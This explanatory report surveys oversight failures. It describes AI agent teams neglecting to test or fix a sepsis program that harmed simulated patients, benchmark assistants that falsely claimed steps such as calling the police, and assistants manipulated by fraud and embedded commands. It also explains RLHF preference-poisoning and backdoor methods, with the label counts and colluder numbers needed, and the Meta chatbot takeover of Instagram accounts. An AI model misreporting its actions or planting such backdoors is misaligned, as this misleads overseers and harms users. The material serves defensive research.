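A reviewer who approves an output without comment may have read it carefully or not at all. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks supervised but in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. The paper argues that organizations treat having a reviewer as proof of control, although that person may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job. This is close to saying that one of the four conditions for effective oversight is missing. Under pressure, reviewers end up confirming outputs instead of evaluating them. The organization can still produce a record showing that a human approved every output, but the record is little evidence that the human could have stopped one.

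The argument comes from a perspective piece with no new data and no estimate of how common the problem is. An experiment in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports part of it. The researchers recorded the clicks, gaze and heart activity of 36 participants as they completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the available checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they either ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. An observer who only counted their clicks might have concluded that they were supervising the agent well.

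Gaube and colleagues warn that fictional oversight can also create an illusion of control and turn individual overseers into scapegoats for failures that began with the designers or the organization.

Kasneci and Kasneci want organizations to test whether reviewers have real power. For safety-critical decisions, they propose a minimum review time, access to the primary evidence, and clear ways to override the system or escalate a case. One named person should be responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the organization should decide in advance which failures will halt a release. To check that these safeguards work, the organization would measure the average review time, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

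Planted errors are probably the best of these measures because the right answer is known. Review time can fall harmlessly, as it did in the mammography study. A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out. Airport security routinely inserts simulated threats into baggage images, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

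The planted errors have to be realistic, however. A company that planted only obvious mistakes might overestimate how much its reviewers catch, since Beck and colleagues found a catch rate of 82% for spelling errors but 31% for a subtle violation. Planting errors constantly may also work better than occasional drills, because the DiagnosUs experiment suggests that people miss less when their feedback includes more positive cases. In the example of the 42 reviewers, 500 planted conversations a day would raise the share of harmful items from 0.9% to 5.6%. Reviewing them would take about 17 hours a day, which is roughly the work of two extra people.

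### When the reviewers are AI agents

Companies that run short of human reviewers can add AI ones, as the company with the doubled output did, but adding reviewers does not necessarily lead to more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within budget.

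Teams mostly made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In another task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how the team did on a different task.

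Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the models, the gap averaged 24 points, and accounting for these behaviours reduced it to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

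Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close it reliably, as did requiring programmers to escalate concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager shared a written safety specification with everyone, and a designated safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file in it. Ordinary reviewers could only ask a colleague to revise one part.

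All of the agents were Claude models and none was trying to deceive the others, so the experiment does not show how such a team would cope with an attack. It does not show that the same remedies would work for people either, although diffusion of responsibility is an old finding about human bystanders. A safety lead who can change every file would also be an obvious target for an attacker.

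## Can the people who label training data change how a model behaves?

The reviewers discussed so far judge what a finished model does. Labellers judge a model's answers while it is still in training, and the model learns from their judgements. A dishonest labeller might therefore change how the model answers everyone, rather than letting through one harmful output as a dishonest reviewer does.

### How a judgement enters a model

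In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Most human judgements enter after this stage. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early study of malicious labellers, describes the usual sequence. The model learns to imitate example conversations, which workers often write. It then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a worker picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

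The reward model learns to score answers from workers' choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a worker prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so a false choice pushes both answers' scores in the wrong direction. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

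What a dishonest labeller can do depends on the job. A worker who writes examples controls the text that the model will imitate, while one who compares answers usually controls only which answer is chosen. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeller who reverses these choices as the most realistic attacker at this stage. The workers behind a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 had more power, because the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Other workers grade single answers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Google's DeepMind asked people whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Ordinary users also act as labellers if a developer trains on their upvotes and downvotes.

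An attacker might also alter the choices that honest workers record. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Asking workers to confirm their labels would therefore be a poor way to detect tampering.

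### A long chain of employers

Most labellers do not work for the developer. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, in a report cited by Tech Policy Press. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Some of these data vendors employ their workers, as Sama does for Meta. Others run platforms where freelancers sign up, such as Scale AI's Outlier.

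A subcontractor may also stand between the AI company and the people who label its data. The Decoder describes Kenyan workers who label videos for Chinese AI companies and get their instructions through WhatsApp groups. The workload can reach 26,000 videos per person per day, which would leave 3.3 seconds for each even if the person never slept. Labels made at that speed can hardly reflect careful judgement. An entire team can lose its job if it misses the quota.

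### What fraud has come to light

Outlier pays workers according to the country they live in, so someone in a poor country can earn more by using an account registered in a rich one. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as buyers, sellers and account holders in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. A man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account in the name of a supposed resident of Spain, using an internet connection that appeared to be Spanish. He said he obtained ten false accounts a day. Another worker said he had recently worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half of the pay.

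These statements come from people who were advertising their services, and some of the market is fraudulent. One seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account. But Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider investigation, provides other evidence of the trade. It reports at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake accounts, and internal records that show Scale AI fighting such fraud. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly answer whether the person who signs up is the one who does the work. The developer relies on the identity check as evidence of who is labelling, but the check only establishes who opened the account.

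Scale AI's own documents also show that bad work got through. According to Futurism, which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Inc., contractors flooded a programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's AI with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid. The documents describe gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning that some contractors had a chatbot write the reasoning that Google wanted from human experts.

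Telling cheats from honest workers was also difficult. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found Scale AI documents open to anyone with the link, including lists of workers suspected of cheating and workers the company had banned by mistake. Outsiders could edit some of the files. If one of those had contained labelling instructions, an attacker could have changed them so that honest workers gave false labels, without recruiting any of them.

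### Poisoned comparisons in the laboratory

Poisoning training data means altering it to change a model's behaviour. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

Rando and Tramèr simulated malicious labellers by altering part of Anthropic's public dataset, in which about 42,500 comparisons concern harmlessness. They added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the workers' choices for those prompts, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. Altering only 212 comparisons (0.5%) reduced how often the reward model preferred the safer answer to prompts with the secret word from 73% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

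Corrupting the finished chatbot took ten times as many false comparisons. The backdoor emerged only when 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were false, though an attack limited to prompts about murder succeeded at 3%. The chatbot is harder to corrupt partly because the attacker can't choose what the language model writes during the last stage of training, and the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model produces one. Rando and Tramèr considered 5% probably impractical, even though they had assumed that nobody checked the labels.

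Later experiments show that the share of false labels an attacker needs depends heavily on the training method. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same Anthropic data with newer models. Under DPO, false labels on 2% of the comparisons created a backdoor that worked every time in one small model, while under PPO even 5% had no meaningful effect.

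The written examples can be poisoned too. Altering 90 of the 4,500 example refusals (2%) created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but later training on unpoisoned comparisons brought its success rate close to zero. Poisoning both the examples and the comparisons was more dangerous. Under DPO, poisoning about 23 of the refusals (0.5%) and at most 1% of the comparisons gave a success rate near 100%. Under PPO, each kind of poisoning failed alone, but the two succeeded together. A developer that buys examples from one vendor and comparisons from another could therefore test each delivery separately, find no danger in either, and still end up with a backdoor.

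Sanderson and colleagues' finding that false comparisons alone were not enough under PPO may also qualify Rando and Tramèr's figure of 5%. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr had included the poisoned data in the earlier stage, where the model learns from examples. They report that the attack also works without this, but the two studies used different models, so 5% is best read as a rough figure for one set-up. Larger models are not always more resistant either, as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found when they tested 22 models in *PoisonBench*.

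Rando and Tramèr's attack on their reward model worked about as well when they altered only the comparisons with the largest gap in harmfulness between the two answers as when they chose comparisons at random. In theory, however, a better-informed attacker could choose more effectively. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO in which reversing a given label always changes the training update by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Suppose the model gives the worker's chosen answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The true label pushes that chance up with a strength of 0.2, and the reversed label pushes it down with a strength of 0.8. At 60%, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6. Because the two pushes are in opposite directions, reversing the label changes the update by the sum of their strengths, which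 is always 1, multiplied by a fixed quantity for each comparison.

An attacker who could see the whole dataset could therefore work out in advance which reversals would add up to the desired change, although finding the best set is computationally hard in general. Kusaka and colleagues show how to achieve a given effect with fewer reversals, also assuming that the attacker can see all the labels. An ordinary worker sees only their own tasks, so someone at the vendor who compiles the dataset would be much better placed to carry out such an attack. The same property also lets defenders calculate before training how much damage each reversal could do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses it to remove comparisons or give them less weight.

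Labellers might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the model toward their own views, without intending to plant a backdoor. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single such person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. The proof uses a worst case in which the person exaggerates their preference about a feature that nobody else cares about, so no other labels counteract theirs. Taking the median of the labellers' estimated preferences limits this influence under certain assumptions.

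Users who vote on a chatbot's answers have even less control than paid labellers, but they may still be able to influence it. In Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues' *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led a small model to choose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. Its answers in its own words still mostly reflected what it had learned earlier. Insecure programming patterns were easier to introduce. With 200 malicious votes out of 2,000, the insecure pattern appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote.

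### Why 250 documents may not mean 250 labels

The best-known result on poisoning concerns pretraining text rather than labeled data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

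Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model on example conversations. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This result matters more for vendors, whose contractors write such examples. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, but that there is less research on the feasibility of this than of planting text on the web.

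Corrupting some models may take more than 250 false comparisons. A poisoned document or example contains the text that the attacker wants the model to learn to produce, while a comparison only indicates which of two existing answers is better. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add comparisons to a dataset. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the dataset, though the analysis covers only simplified models. Rando and Tramèr also found indirect signs that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. Letting the model practise twice on data with 3% poison exposed it to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor.

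However, in the experiments with user votes, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes do little to cancel the malicious ones because they concern other subjects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's experiments did not contain the secret word either, yet the share mattered there. The share isn't always decisive in reinforcement learning, either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that when a program rather than a reward model checked the answers, about 200 poisoned samples were enough, regardless of dataset size. It is still unclear whether a larger dataset makes an attack through human comparisons harder.

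Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through that later training after 0.1% of the pretraining data had been poisoned. Its results suggest that larger models may retain backdoors better.

### How many workers would have to collude?

Suppose a vendor randomly assigns 100,000 comparisons to 1,000 workers, and each comparison gets one label. Each worker then provides 100 labels, or 0.1% of the total. Five colluding workers who lie every time would reach the 0.5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and 50 would reach the 5% that corrupted the chatbot.

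Now suppose that three different workers label each comparison and the majority decides. If honest workers never make mistakes, the colluders control the result only when at least two of them happen to label it. If they make up a share p of the workforce, this happens in about 3p² − 2p³ of comparisons, so they now need 42 people to reach 0.5%.

But honest workers make mistakes. If each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, a lone colluder wins whenever at least one of the two honest colleagues is wrong. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Each worker now labels 300 comparisons, so a colluder can expect to win about 57 of them without an accomplice, compared with 100 when each comparison had only one label. The table counts every comparison that a colluder labelled and in which the wrong answer won.

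| Share of comparisons corrupted | One label each | Three labels, honest workers never wrong | Three labels, honest workers wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 workers | 42 workers | 9 workers |
| 2% | 20 workers | 85 workers | 32 workers |
| 5% | 50 workers | 136 workers | 72 workers |

Labelling each comparison three times triples the cost, but in the last column it adds only four people to the smallest conspiracy. Real comparisons may be harder to judge than the example assumes. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on only 63% of comparisons.

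The colluders would also need to stay hidden, and a worker who lies every time is fairly easy to catch. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) collected up to six labels per item for a test dataset and used a statistical model to find and remove unreliable workers. By contrast, Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement for its 2022 dataset, and banned only a small number whose data was very poor. If the colluders lied on only one comparison in ten, they would need 50 people instead of five to corrupt 0.5% of the comparisons when each has one label. With three labels per comparison and colleagues who never made mistakes, they would need 136 people instead of 42, if they all lied on the same tenth of the comparisons.

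These figures are numbers of accounts rather than people, because one person may control several accounts. A man who told AlgorithmWatch that he managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts, almost as many as the 42 in the table. This is some evidence that a vendor's fraud checks can detect and block a group of this size, though he did not know how Outlier had detected his accounts.

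### Has anyone sabotaged a model this way?

No public case appears to show a labeller deliberately changing how a deployed model behaves. The people in the investigations wanted better pay, or pay for no work. They deceived the vendor about who and where they were, and sometimes about whether a human had done the task. The spam in Google's programme got past Scale AI's quality control, but that does not show that it changed any Google model.

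Careless labels probably do less damage than targeted ones. Wu had to reverse between one-sixth and one-third of comparisons at random to halve the strength of the reward model's preferences. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas colluding workers would all push in the same direction. The damage was much worse when Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest in quality. False labels on such comparisons are also the hardest to prove dishonest.

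Two accidents, neither involving an attack, show that faulty feedback can escape notice or reach the public. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, which Hillel and colleagues cite as a warning about learning from users' feedback.

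The lack of known sabotage is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward models did as well as clean ones on ordinary prompts. The workers' motives are a better reason to think sabotage is rare. One of the Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, so someone who rents an account for the income has good reason to label carefully. But a saboteur could rent the same account, and the vendor's records would still list the worker as a verified resident of Canada.

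## How do attackers deceive support staff, human and AI?

Like the data vendors with their rented accounts, support desks have to work out who somebody is from what that person tells or shows them. Mistakes matter more at a support desk, because a support worker can often reset a password, replace the email address on an account or switch off a second login step. At an AI company, some customers have models with reduced safeguards, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts gets access to that model. An employee's login may open the tools staff use to read flagged conversations or change settings.

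Support staff are also under pressure to say yes. Most people who ask for a reset are honest and annoyed, and managers tend to judge a support desk by how quickly and pleasantly it helps them. Refusing a real customer brings an immediate complaint, while a reset for a thief may go unnoticed for weeks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had faced this pressure for years. NAAG (2024), the association of US state attorneys general, wrote to the company about stolen accounts, quoting a locked-out user who had found "no customer support" and only dead ends online. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations and promised faster and simpler account recovery.

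In most attacks on support desks, the attacker claims an identity, gives a plausible reason for urgency, and asks for a privileged action that the desk can take without independent proof. Proof is independent if it reaches the desk through a channel the claimant does not control, such as a call to the phone number already on file. Knowing the customer's date of birth is much weaker proof, since a thief can buy that information. Urgency works because real customers are often in a hurry, and one who cannot log in an hour before a deadline sounds much like an attacker pretending to be in that position. Forged police requests for user data follow the same pattern, except that the attacker claims to be an officer instead of a customer.

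### Twitter, Marks and Spencer, Coinbase

In July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to work for the company's IT help desk, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020). They said they were calling about a problem with the remote-access software, which was believable because most employees had recently started working from home. Some employees entered their passwords on a copy of the login page and then approved the attackers' second login step. Others were suspicious and reported the calls, but the attackers needed to deceive only a few employees.

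The attackers, one of whom was 17, gained access to the internal tools that Twitter's staff used to manage users' accounts. They targeted 130 accounts and posted from 45, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. A fake giveaway brought them about $118,000 in bitcoin.

Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, suffered far more damage from an attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. Journalists reported that an outsourced help desk had reset an employee's login for the attackers, but Norman did not confirm this. Once inside the company's network, the attackers stole customers' contact details and order histories and deployed ransomware. Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million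 in operating profit.

Attackers bribed support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, instead of deceiving them. The company disclosed in May 2025 that support contractors outside the United States had taken bribes to copy customer records. The attackers obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents, partial social security numbers and account balances for 69,461 people, but no passwords or direct access to customer funds. They then demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay. The company estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million.

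The criminals paid the bribe for records that would help them pose as Coinbase when they contacted its customers. A caller who knows a customer's balance and the last digits of their social security number sounds like someone from the exchange. The same records would help a thief pose as the customer and answer a support desk's security questions, so records stolen from one desk can weaken the checks at many others.

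None of these attackers was after an AI system. At Meta, an AI system was doing the support work.

### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March. Meta said the assistant would typically respond in under five seconds and could carry out some requests itself, including password resets. It could do this on Facebook, and Meta planned to add the same ability on Instagram. But according to Meta, the assistant had already started helping people who could not log in to either service, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

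The attackers used a tool for locked-out Instagram users, which press reports call the Meta AI support assistant and Meta's lawyers call High Touch Support. An attacker opened a chat about somebody else's account and asked the assistant to link a new email address to it. The system sent a code to the new address, the attacker entered the code in the chat, and the assistant offered a password reset, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*. This apparent identity check showed only that the attacker could read their own email.

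Location was supposed to provide some protection, and Meta had told users in December that its systems were better than ever at recognizing familiar places. The attackers pretended to be near their targets, which was possible because location is also evidence that the claimant controls.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, about six weeks later. People on the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, the day Meta discovered the breach. That weekend, after instructions had begun to circulate, somebody defaced the accounts of the Obama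 White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. Meta confirmed that the White House account had been hacked but disputed that this method was used, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Maine's listing gives the number of people affected as 20,225. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), its letter to state attorneys general, the company counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had likely entered. The rightful owners may have requested some of those resets, so Meta calls its count an upper bound. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports the same qualification from the letter to Maine. The figure of "at least 20,225" in this week in security's *Meta confirms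 thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* therefore wrongly presents an upper bound as a lower bound.

Anyone who got into an account could read its private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Many of the intruders apparently wanted the account names. Collectors value short Instagram names, and the people who posted a video of the method boasted that they had taken names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

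Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could log in again. Two days later, more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. The public evidence doesn't show whether it did. Some of those users may have been locked out by Meta's new identity check, which blocked owners as well as thieves. Victims also complained that they could not reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

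### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports differed on whether it had protected anyone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers had bypassed it entirely, and Quartz (2026) also described a bypass.

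Meta's letter contradicts them, stating that an attacker who reset the password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attackers who released the video also said that the method had failed against every account with two-factor authentication, although they had reason to exaggerate its success. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to state that such accounts had received password resets but had not been taken over.

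The confusion probably arose because the tool reset passwords without requiring two-factor authentication, which was needed only to log in afterwards. Meta left accounts with two-factor authentication out of its count of 20,225, so the figure does not show how well that protection worked, and the tool may have reset more passwords for strangers than the count includes.

This protection survives only as long as the support desk cannot remove it. Many desks can, because people lose their phones.

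### Was the model at fault?

Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code kept the system from properly comparing the email address in the request with the one on file. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) also places the fault outside the model. A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The standard example, from 1988, is a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission got the compiler to write to the file. On this view, a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, and the remedy is a check that runs outside the conversation, where nothing the attacker types can influence it.

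In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this particular trick, but argues that many others exist and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

The details of the case suggest that the attack worked because of the missing check. The request that 404 Media quotes is short, plain and polite, and contains no text designed to confuse a language model. A human clerk with the same button, who believed that the system compared the addresses, might well have pressed it, so by the test of the imagined clerk this was an organizational attack.

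"Functioned as intended" still isn't a good defence, because Meta had given the assistant a power that was safe only if one comparison worked, and for six weeks nobody noticed that it didn't. If the count is roughly right, the tool reset passwords for about 460 vulnerable accounts a day at the request of strangers. The accounts had little in common except that each was suddenly acquiring an unfamiliar address, a pattern that monitoring could have caught even if every individual request looked normal. Quoted in Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, the technology analyst Gergely Orosz blames Instagram's incentives, which he says encouraged engineers to use AI everywhere and gave them no reason to work on security.

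Some human support workers would have stopped the attack. The Next Web asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, and Stack Overflow imagines a support worker who senses something wrong when a stranger reroutes a celebrity's email. But Twitter's employees let attackers in, and so, if the press reports are right, did the help desk that served Marks and Spencer. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can talk human support staff into giving them access, and that AI bots are just as eager to help. A human desk would probably have done more to limit the scale of the attack than to prevent it, because people work slowly and somebody in a large team is likely to mention the odd requests to a colleague.

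Schneier's objection still applies to users who have lost access to both their password and their email account. Stack Overflow proposed checking whether the person in the chat has already logged in as the owner, but a locked-out person by definition has not. Meta's planned repair compares the address in the request with the one on file, which works only for people who still have their email account. Recovery desks exist partly for people who don't, and someone or something has to weigh the weaker evidence they can offer, such as the selfie video that Meta introduced as an optional proof of identity in 2025. If a language model weighed that evidence in a chat, it would be making exactly the kind of judgement that Schneier distrusts.

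### Lying to an AI agent

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 language models judge a stranger's story when acting as personal assistants with access to a simulated user's payments, contacts and passwords. Another model played a fraudster that could message the assistant but not tamper with its instructions or tools. The fraudster typically built trust, asked for something small and then raised its demands. The benchmark has 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English, based on documented frauds. An attack succeeded if the assistant transferred money without authorization or leaked sensitive information.

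The stories deceived every model at least some of the time. In the Chinese tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tasks, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

The assistants rarely checked what they were told. Without extra safety instructions, DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, verifying 31.6% of the claims it had occasion to check in the Chinese tasks, but the fraudster still succeeded against it three times out of four. GPT-6 verified only 13.8% yet resisted the fraud best. Checking may have helped so little partly because, in a quarter of the tasks, accomplices had taken over the channels the assistant would use for checking and confirmed the lie. The assistants also claimed to have taken steps they had not taken, such as calling the police, so a supervisor who read only the conversation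 would think they had been careful.

He, Han and colleagues also gave two of the models written safety instructions, and repeated the attacks after hiding commands for the model among the fraudster's lies.

| Model, Chinese tasks | Success of lies alone | Success of lies with embedded commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
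| GLM-5 with safety instructions | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

The instructions almost stopped GPT-5.4 from falling for ordinary lies, a far larger effect than any training programme for human staff has achieved in the big field trials. But adding commands to the same kind of story brought the success rate back to 45%. Embedded commands made Claude Opus 4.6 harder to fool, perhaps because they exposed the fraudster. A company that tests its support agent only against prompt attacks could therefore learn little about how it handles a convincing lie, and vice versa. The benchmark tests assistants that serve one user, so the percentages do not apply directly to a company's support desk.

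An agent can also recognize a lie and still check it badly. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester told two agents that somebody had compromised their owner's account. Both identified the message as social engineering and refused to comply. But to make sure, they messaged that same account on Discord, a chat service, to confirm that all was well. A thief in control of the account would have given the same reassuring answer. Meta's system made a similar mistake when it sent the code to an address the claimant had supplied.

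### Machine-written emails and cloned voices

Attackers can also use AI to deceive human staff. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison for email. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted who clicked a link. Of those sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and the same for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a human could correct the AI's work, it was 56%.

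With about 25 people per group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether AI or the experts wrote more effective emails, but tailored emails almost certainly worked better than generic ones. In 2023, IBM's security team ran a larger test at a healthcare company, sending about 800 employees an email written by the team's specialists and about 800 others an email written by ChatGPT. Slightly more recipients clicked in the specialists' email (14% against 11%), but the difference could be due to chance.

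The two differed most in how long they took. IBM's specialists needed about 16 hours for their email, and the model needed five minutes. Tailored deception used to be worth the effort only for valuable targets, but a model makes it fast enough for an attacker to tailor an email to every person on a support team. Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, so their results probably understate what current ones can do.

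For a help desk that works by phone, recognizing a colleague's voice is poor evidence that the colleague is calling. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners compared recordings of real people with AI copies of their voices and took the copy for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognized the artificial ones only about 60% of the time. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found a somewhat higher detection rate, 73%, among 529 listeners, but playing people examples of fake speech beforehand improved detection only slightly.

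An attacker may not need a familiar voice. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller that held a conversation and tried to extract confidential information. The 240 participants played employees of an invented company, and about half disclosed some of that information. Roughly three-quarters of those who had received no warning did so, compared with about a third of those given the most explicit warning. People guard invented secrets less carefully than real ones, so the absolute rates may be too high. The difference between the groups is more informative and suggests that a warning shortly before the call helps.

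### What training achieves

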